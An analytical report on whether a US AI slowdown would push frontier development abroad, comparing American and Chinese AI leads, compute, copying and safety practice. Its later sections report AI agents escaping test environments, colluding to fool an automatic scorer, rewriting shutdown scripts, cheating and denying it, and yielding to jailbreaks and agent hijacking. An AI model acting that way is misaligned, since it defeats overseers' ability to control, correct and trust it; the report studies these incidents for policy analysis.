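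Most of the stem-cell scientists adapted without emigrating. The policy made this easy because it restricted only federal money. Private donors could still pay for the work, and in 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for it. A pause that applied to private AI companies couldn't be avoided by finding other funding, so the researchers who cared most about building frontier AI would have more reason to leave. But they would need more from a new country than a stem-cell scientist, who can restart with a laboratory and a few colleagues. They would need an employer with a huge number of chips, and few countries outside the United States and China have one.

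Whether researchers leave also depends on how long the pause lasts. During a ninety-day wait, a company would keep paying its researchers, and most would have other projects. Moving a family abroad makes little sense unless the researcher expects the restriction to last for years. Foreign offers would become more tempting if employers began laying people off, or if company shares, which make up much of a senior researcher's pay, lost their value.

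### Why companies often comply

The simplest reason for companies to stay is that leaving may not exempt them from the rules. SB 1047 would still have applied to a company that moved to Texas, as long as it kept doing business in California. The European Union's AI Act likewise applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market.

British copyright law covers only copying that takes place in Britain, so a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training on its photographs, but dropped the central claim in 2025 because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. OpenAI told the British government's consultation on copyright and AI that legal rules affect where developers train their models. The European Union's AI Act addresses this problem by requiring developers who sell in Europe to have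 a policy for respecting European copyright wherever they train. Britain could do the same, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) cautions that Britain lacks the European Union's power to shape markets.

That power can extend beyond the regulator's own territory. If a company must make a compliant product for a large market, it may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. This is called the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year, including $3 billion in the country with the rule. Following the rule everywhere would cost $300 million a year, maintaining two versions would cost $500 million, and leaving the country would cost $3 billion. The company would therefore follow the rule everywhere, and customers in other countries would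 get the safer product too.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lists the conditions under which companies apply one market's strict rules worldwide. The market must be large, and multinational companies must serve it. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and the regulator must be competent enough to enforce them without making compliance needlessly hard. Customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product somewhat worse or more expensive. Separate versions for different markets must be costly to produce, as they are when a rule affects a choice that developers make early. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect was likely for parts of the EU's AI Act, such as its requirements for medical devices and for some systems that manage workers. They also expected other governments to copy some of the rules, which is a second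 form of the effect.

AI rules have also spread from one US state to another. New York passed a frontier AI law in 2025, and its governor had it revised to follow California's SB 53 closely before signing. Safety frameworks spread easily too, because anyone can read a framework that a company publishes for California.

A slowdown would meet fewer of these conditions than a disclosure rule. If the rule in the example stopped the company from training a stronger model for a year, and the company expected to lose $4 billion in sales to competitors as a result, it would lose less by giving up the $3 billion market. But it might not have to give up the market. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper from before SB 53, points out that a developer could save a copy of a model partway through training, then sell this weaker copy in California and the finished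 model elsewhere. Largely for this reason, and because he saw little public demand for such rules, Josephson gave rules based on training compute only a 20% chance of spreading beyond the state, compared with 80% for rules on training data. California later passed a law that uses a compute threshold, so he underestimated the demand, but his point about partly trained copies still holds for any rule that covers only the models a company sells.

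The threat of losing market access also does little to constrain a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research, or one that a government pays to build AI for military use.

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then decides whether to pursue those that evade. As a last resort, companies can leave the market. The table lists the four possible outcomes. Its last column applies them to an AI slowdown, which Lancieri and colleagues do not discuss.

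| Outcome | When it is likely | Effect on a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Officials see little harm, companies have captured the government, or enforcement costs too much | Development continues at home |
| Compliance | Evading costs more than complying, or companies fear tougher rules later | Development falls at home, but rivals can still gain staff and customers |
| Partial evasion | The government lacks the skill or the will to close loopholes | Developers that obey lose ground to those that do not |
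| Withdrawal | Complying costs more than the market is worth | Home customers lose the product, and development may continue abroad |

Compliance depends on enforcement. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and kept it from enforcing the GDPR properly. Frontier AI should be easier to police in one respect, because there are so few developers. But a regulator has to know what a company is doing in data centres in other countries, which is harder than checking a product on sale. Refusing to sell at home will not free a company to train abroad if the law covers everything the country's citizens and its companies' subsidiaries do.

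Governments also respond to one another. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that Europe will soon set the world's AI rules, because countries now treat AI as a matter of national security. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for things like data centres and training data, and to cooperate only where they clearly benefit. Siegmann and Anderljung were more hopeful about Europe's influence, but they wrote before ChatGPT was released. Events since then partly support both views. Most of the leading American developers signed Europe's code, which suggests that a large market still has a strong influence on companies. But Meta and Apple showed that they could delay products in Europe while releasing them elsewhere.

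The journal article *AI regulation* (2025) describes a trade-off. A country that regulates only work within its borders encourages companies to work elsewhere. Extending its rules to work done abroad gives companies less to gain by moving, but makes clashes more likely with other governments, which may respond with conflicting rules. Some countries with similar interests may then agree on common rules. A company that wanted to escape a slowdown would have to find a country outside that group with enough chips, and enough customers to pay for them.

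## If the United States slowed, would China catch up?

China probably would not catch up during a slowdown of a few months, but it could during one that lasted a year or more. The best Chinese models are less than a year behind the best American ones, so a long enough slowdown would erase the American lead if Chinese developers kept up their present pace. They might slow down too, because some of their progress comes from copying American work.

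China differs from Malaysia and the Gulf. It already has its own frontier developers, chip designers and cloud companies, so AI development there could continue even if no American company or researcher moved there.

### The debate in Washington

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*).

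Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States on AI. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026) also quotes him as saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the most specific claim. Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026) reports that he first said China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development. Two days later he said that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also reports that he favoured independent auditors and more transparency, and thought companies should slow down on their own if they wanted to. But if every American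 company slowed down voluntarily, China would have the same chance to catch up as if a law had required it.

All three men were talking about the American lead, which China could erase without any leakage. Amodei worries about this too. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the proposed slowdown as an American strategy to contain China. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported that the two American camps wanted the same thing. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said the companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised fear-mongering and called for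 countries to develop AI together.

A party newspaper is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe in private. But if they think the slowdown is a trick, they have no reason to copy it. They might take an actual halt to training more seriously than an essay proposing one. The two governments have since agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

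### How large is the lead?

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American lead in research at a few months.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the top American models outperformed the top Chinese ones by only 2.7%. Qi also cites an analysis by the bank JPMorgan, which judged that two Chinese models released last summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier. A percentage gap doesn't convert easily into months. If two models score near the maximum on a test, the gap between them will be small even if one is far more capable. Comparisons of public models also leave out any models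 that American companies have built but not released.

The American advantage in compute is much larger, but estimates vary. The lowest one cited here comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that projected how many AI chips each country would have at the end of 2025.

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | AI chips, end of 2025 (projected) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
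| Epoch AI | Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% of world total | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Compute sold since 2022, October 2026 | 72% of world total | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI compute, October 2026 | not given | not given | 9 to 1 |

The first ratio is low mainly because it counts weak and strong chips equally, and American companies have better chips. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China, and including them would lower the ratio further.

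The United States has nine times as much compute as China. If China's compute grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, the recent global rate, it would reach the current American level in about 22 months. So China seems to be almost two years behind in compute but only about seven months behind in models.

This difference has two likely explanations. Chinese developers may need only a fraction of America's chips to train a competitive model, in which case they could keep going if American developers slowed down. Or they may be making up for their lack of chips by copying American work, in which case an American slowdown would slow them too. Both are probably true to some extent, and much of the disagreement about a slowdown is about how much each one matters.

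### Why a slowdown might be affordable

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage, which is its compute. Parrack proposes running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they continue to serve customers with their existing models.

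Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. So if the two companies' models were equally capable, the American company's research might be only about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship holds for smaller amounts of compute, the American company could give up about 70% of its research compute before its research slowed to the Chinese company's speed.

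The freed chips could do other work. Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China would have half a unit left for everything else, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each used half a unit for separate research, the country would still have seven units left, or 14 times as much as China.

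RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also attributes the American advantage to scale. China can train competitive models with less compute, but it lacks the economies of scale that let the United States deploy AI widely and try more approaches.

Parrack also doubts that going as fast as possible is the fastest way to make progress. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its AI agents also escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If a steadier pace prevented such failures, a company might lose little or no time by slowing down. This is plausible for a mild slowdown, but a company running at half speed for a year would lose no time only if it avoided accidents that would otherwise have delayed it by six months.

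The argument also depends on American companies continuing to buy chips. Suppose the slowdown discouraged investors, so that American compute only doubled each year while China's grew 3.3-fold. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 9:1 to about 5.5:1 after one year and 3.3:1 after two. A cap on research compute might not have this effect, because companies could still earn money from the chips. A full pause would be riskier, because companies would have only ageing models to sell.

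Scott Alexander makes a narrower argument about light safety laws, such as California's SB 53, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guesses that testing for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, these costs would reduce that to 9.8 times.

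Even if a 2% cost slowed progress by 2%, the loss would be about a week a year. But this estimate doesn't cover a much larger slowdown, such as a pause or a rule that halves the speed of research. Alexander accepts that stronger rules could one day slow American AI substantially, and that this would matter more once China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

He thinks chip exports matter far more than light safety rules. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. With no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. The ratio would fall to about 10 with smuggling at its usual rate, and to about 2 if the United States allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

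A 2% loss is trivial compared with that, but a strong slowdown is not. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, halving an American company's research speed would be equivalent to taking away three-quarters of its research compute. For research, that is almost as large as the fall in the ratio from 10 to 2. But the company would still have the chips and could put them back into research when the slowdown ended.

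The light rules might even help the United States stay ahead. Alexander notes that SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, which could make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. He also argues that China plans to stay one or two years behind and win by using AI more widely in factories, drones and robots. If that's right, rules that discourage hospitals and small businesses from using AI would hurt the American position more than rules for a few frontier developers would.

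### Why compute might not protect the lead

CSIS argues against comparing national chip totals, because China could match American models by giving one developer enough chips, even if the country as a whole remained far behind. When CSIS published its paper, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, and it estimated that China could already build clusters of that size. It thought China could possibly keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips.

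The distribution of chips among companies matters. Suppose the United States has nine million chips, divided equally among six companies, and China has one million. Each American company would have 1.5 million, only 50% more than China could give to a single developer. In practice, Chinese companies also compete for chips and use many of them to serve customers. China also has very few of the world's largest AI data centres, so there is little public sign of such concentration yet. But CSIS expects China to hide its progress, perhaps by building clusters at old industrial sites where heavy electricity use would not look unusual. It suggests that the United States might discover a major Chinese advance one or two years late. An American government could then plan a slowdown around a lead that no longer existed.

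The same paper predicts that this strategy will fail in the long run, because if a frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030, China won't be able to get enough from smuggling, weaker chips made for export and its own factories. This prediction assumes that frontier models will keep needing more chips. An American cap on the size of training runs would stop that growth, and a country without enough chips for an uncapped 2030 model might have enough for one within the cap.

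The timing of a slowdown matters for the same reason. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that AI will speed up its own development most sharply in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, will still be behind and the country will still depend partly on smuggling. If so, a slowdown now would come while China is short of chips, which may no longer be true in the 2030s. Chinese companies are also looking for ways around the shortage. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that they had turned to better algorithms and engineering because they lacked their American competitors' compute and capital.

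Theft could erase a lead of any size. Parrack says the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or research secrets, and notes that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

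A slowdown would make a stolen model useful for longer, though it would not cause the theft. If the thieves learned nothing from the model, American developers could open a new seven-month gap in seven months at full speed, but would need 14 months at half speed. Parrack responds that companies could use a slowdown to improve their security, but a rule limited to training would not guarantee that they spent the time on it.

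Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and has long favoured stricter export controls, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened those controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese companies have caught up with the frontier. The outcome depends on how well the United States protects its compute and models, so a slowdown with better protection might leave it further ahead than developing AI at full speed without it.

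### How much do Chinese developers copy?

Distillation is the best-documented form of copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month. In September, Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies were distilling closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

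The accusers have an interest in making their competitors' success look like theft, but Anthropic's count is fairly specific evidence that the companies valued access to its newest models. It doesn't establish how much worse their own models would have been without that access. A company can't build a strong model from another model's answers without chips, a capable model to start with and people who know how to train it.

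Published research has helped Chinese developers from the start. Like their American competitors, they build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Early Chinese models such as 01.AI's Yi also borrowed the architecture of Meta's Llama. The leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their best models, so published research has probably become less important to Chinese developers.

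A rival can learn a lot from knowing that something works, even if the method is unpublished. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. DeepSeek had to work out much of the method for itself, but it knew the approach was worth pursuing.

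A follower can save a great deal of compute by learning from the leader's experiments, because it can skip some of the ones that failed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work rather than on the final training of the models it released. If the leader runs fewer experiments during a slowdown, the follower has to run more of its own.

Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to lead its basic AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist. A slowdown could increase this flow, at least for a while, if it left American companies with less interesting work to offer. After that, researchers who left would have fewer new ideas to take with them.

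There is also evidence that Chinese developers could make considerable progress alone. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. American companies can also learn from Chinese ones, since DeepSeek has published its methods for training models cheaply. Alexander thinks most advances spread quickly between the two countries, or are stolen, and sees no good evidence that Chinese developers get more out of each chip than American ones.

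This evidence does not show precisely how much Chinese progress depends on American work. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would probably continue, but more slowly.

### Working out the remaining lead

A simple formula shows how much that share matters. Let m be the American lead in months, T the length of the slowdown in months, and f the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. Let s be the speed of American progress during the slowdown as a fraction of its normal speed, so s is 0.5 at half speed and 0 in a full pause. The formula assumes that both countries normally advance at the same speed, and it measures progress in months at that speed.

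During the slowdown, the United States makes sT months of progress. In China, the independent share, 1 − f, continues at full speed, and the dependent share slows as much as American progress does. China therefore makes T(1 − f + fs) months of progress. Adding the American progress to the original lead and subtracting the Chinese progress gives

remaining lead = m − T(1 − f)(1 − s)

Suppose the lead is seven months, as in Epoch AI's average, and the United States runs at half speed for a year. It makes six months of progress instead of 12. If f is zero, China makes its usual 12 months of progress, and the lead falls to one month. If f is 0.5, China makes only nine months of progress, and the lead falls to four months.

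With the same numbers, American progress falls by six months. If f is 0.5, Chinese progress falls by three months, so the leakage rate, L, is −3/6, or −50%. In general, the slowdown reduces American progress by T(1 − s) and Chinese progress by f times as much, so L equals −f. If f is zero, L is also zero, but the United States still loses six months of its lead.

The Chinese government might also see an opening and speed up its own programme. Let r be the resulting increase in the speed of Chinese progress, as a fraction of its normal speed. The lead then falls by a further rT months, and L becomes −f + r/(1 − s). The table shows the results for a year at half speed, starting from a seven-month lead.

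| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress (f) | Chinese speed-up (r) | L | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | United States, 1 month |
| 0 | 10% | 20% | China, 0.2 months |
| 0 | 25% | 50% | China, 2 months |
| 0.5 | none | −50% | United States, 4 months |
| 0.5 | 10% | −30% | United States, 2.8 months |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% | United States, 1 month |

In the last row, the speed-up exactly cancels what China loses from having less to copy. That speed-up would be hard to achieve. If half of Chinese progress comes from its own research, raising total progress by 25% requires making that research 50% faster, which would take 2.25 times as much research compute under the square-root relationship. Even a 10% rise in total progress would take 44% more compute. China could get some of it by moving chips from serving customers to research or by smuggling more.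 It could get much more if the United States sold it advanced chips, so export controls would matter even more during a slowdown than they do now.

Parrack's figures allow a rough guess at f. If an American company does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, the Chinese company's own work would account for about 53% of the progress it needs to keep up. If the other 47% all came from American advances, f would be 0.47, close to the value in the second half of the table. But some of it could come from more efficient methods or from spending a larger share of compute on research, so 0.47 is more likely to be too high than too low. The estimate also depends on the 1.9 figure, which is uncertain.

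The formula also assumes that Chinese developers feel an American slowdown immediately. That may be nearly true of distillation, since MiniMax switched to a new model within a day, but other knowledge takes longer to arrive. If American advances take seven months to reach China, the first seven months of the slowdown have no effect there. With f at 0.5, China would lose 1.25 months of progress over the year instead of three. The American lead would fall to about two months rather than four, and L would be −21%.

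The slowdowns that American companies have proposed so far would reduce the US lead by a fairly small amount. Lifland estimated that Amodei's proposed mandatory wait between models would cause a delay of about two months. That would cut a seven-month lead to five months if f is zero, or six if f is 0.5. A full pause would reduce the lead much more. If China didn't speed up, it would catch up after seven months if f is zero and after 14 if f is 0.5. If the United States slowed to half speed instead, those times would double to 14 and 28 months.

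## Would AI built elsewhere be more dangerous?

AI from China's leading developers is probably more dangerous than equally capable AI from the most careful American ones, but the difference looks closer to a factor of two than a factor of ten. If an American company moved a project to Canada or Britain, the danger would probably stay about the same. The relative hazard, k, is the ratio of the danger of AI built elsewhere to that of equally capable AI built at home. If the leakage rate, L, were 14%, the average forecast for carbon leakage, it would cancel a slowdown's whole benefit only if k were above 7.

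### What k has to measure

AI development can do harm in at least three ways. A system can cause an accident, in the worst case by escaping its developer's control. Outsiders can misuse it, for example to break into computers or make a biological weapon. The company or government that holds it can also do harm on purpose, by using it to fight a war or repress its own people. A developer can be careful about one and careless about another, so an analyst needs a separate ratio for each.

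The overall k is the average of these ratios, weighted by each harm's share of the risk at home. Suppose accidents account for 50% of the risk from American development, misuse for 30% and deliberate harm by the holder for 20%. If the same work in China carried the same risk of accidents, three times the risk of misuse and twice the risk of deliberate harm, k would be (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.2 × 2), or 1.8.

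k also depends on which developers slow down and which ones take over the work. It is high if a careful American company stops and a careless foreign one wins its customers, but it could be below 1 if the careless company is the one that stops. Any estimate of k has to compare equally capable models. Chinese models can do less damage today partly because they are weaker, but any work that leaks to China would make them stronger.

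### Grades for safety practice

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero. "Existential safety" covers research and plans for keeping much more capable systems under control.

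| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F | F |
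| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But two of the three Chinese companies scored higher than xAI, and the same two did better than Meta on current harms.

Dividing 1.78 by 0.74 gives 2.4, but that isn't an estimate of k, because nobody knows how a grade translates into a chance of disaster. The index also gives credit for disclosure. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the survey, and some of the others may take precautions they don't publish. On existential safety, the area closest to loss of control, the best companies earned only a D+. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

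### How Chinese models behave in tests

Tests of finished models give more direct evidence about misuse. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluated DeepSeek's models. It sent them malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models.

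The gap had narrowed in some respects by July 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

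The same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the test does not compare safeguards.

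DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation of one of its models but had no say over the findings. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, compared the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and one from OpenAI. The model was much safer than its predecessor and less capable of dangerous tasks than the best models. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Extra guardrails, such as filters around the model, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

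Concordia AI also tested for loss of control. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. It often detected that it was being tested, so it might act differently in real use. American models have also resisted shutdown in other experiments, so these rates alone don't establish that Chinese models are more dangerous in this way.

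### The spread among American models

The security company Gray Swan tests 20 models in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes a large file that another team is still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results from the tracker's December launch.

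| Model or group | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best and worst models in the test are both American, and the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The Chinese models fall in between, in the same group as those of Nvidia, an American company. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise because each model ran each scenario only five times. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%, but this imprecision is too small to explain most of the differences between models.

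The developers with the best scores have also had serious failures. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The break-in at Hugging Face came from the same test. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment and that Anthropic and Meta have had similar breaches.

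These incidents don't show which country's AI is safer. American companies run more agents and disclose more about what goes wrong, so a simple count would make them look worse. Controlled tests are fairer, but their results can conflict. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an earlier version of the model that led Gray Swan's ranking carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's older models. The institute had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks. It also tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

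### What Chinese law requires

Abiri argues that China's supposed lack of AI rules is largely a myth. This is true of AI that companies offer to the Chinese public. Since August 2023, a company has had to register such a service and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Under a government standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample, and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

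China has continued to add AI rules in 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a ban on AI companions for children and proposals for eight new standards, mostly about the security of AI agents. The proposals cover near-term problems such as data leaks, as well as limits on how far agents can act alone and ways for people to intervene.

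No American law requires a company to get a chatbot approved before launch, but the federal government can still intervene. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security.

The Chinese rules leave out much of what matters for k. The 2023 rules exempt research and systems used only inside a company, so a developer could train a very dangerous model without triggering them. The official tests mostly cover content, such as political speech, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. China's national AI safety framework discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. California's SB 53 covers models used only internally, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk either.

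Chinese experts have studied these dangers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier Concordia AI report, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 research groups that wrote many of them. But we can't tell from research papers what companies do. *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

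Abiri's point therefore weakens the claim that China is racing ahead without restraint, but it doesn't show that k is 1. China regulates the content AI produces for the public more strictly than the United States does, but regulates frontier development rather loosely. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index similarly criticized the Chinese companies, and thought none should simply wait for the government to tell it what to do about the most serious risks.

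### Destinations other than China

If an American developer moved a project to its own office in London or Toronto, much of the same staff could build the same model with the same precautions. The risk would change little, so k would be close to 1. k could be somewhat higher if the most cautious employees stayed behind, or if the new site were easier to attack or steal from, a particular concern in the Gulf.

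Some destinations have stricter laws than the United States. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. South Korea has had a national AI law since January 2026, with safety duties for the largest models. A project that moved to one of these places might become safer, so k could fall below 1.

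However, strict laws don't guarantee that companies will be careful. Mistral, which is based in France, came last in the AI Safety Index. The index only used evidence up to June 2026, and the European Commission could not fine developers under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until that August, so those rules may have more effect later. For now, a developer's own habits seem a better guide to its safety than the country it works in.

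### Models that anyone can download

The best reason to expect more misuse of AI built in China is that leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's filters, or retrain it to stop refusing requests. A company that keeps its weights private can block an abusive customer or fix a weakness after release, but nobody can recall weights that are already public.

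For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it had added several layers of protection. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. But the model was available by the end of September, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work against Anthropic's Claude models.

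The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result. But independent evidence also suggests the model could be dangerous. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 complex cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

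Open models also help defenders, who can use them to find and fix security flaws, and independent researchers, who can examine them more closely than a model they can reach only over the internet. The delay before open models match closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview about five months before it reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. The defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. If an American slowdown shortened that delay, defenders would have less time, and the misuse part of k would rise.

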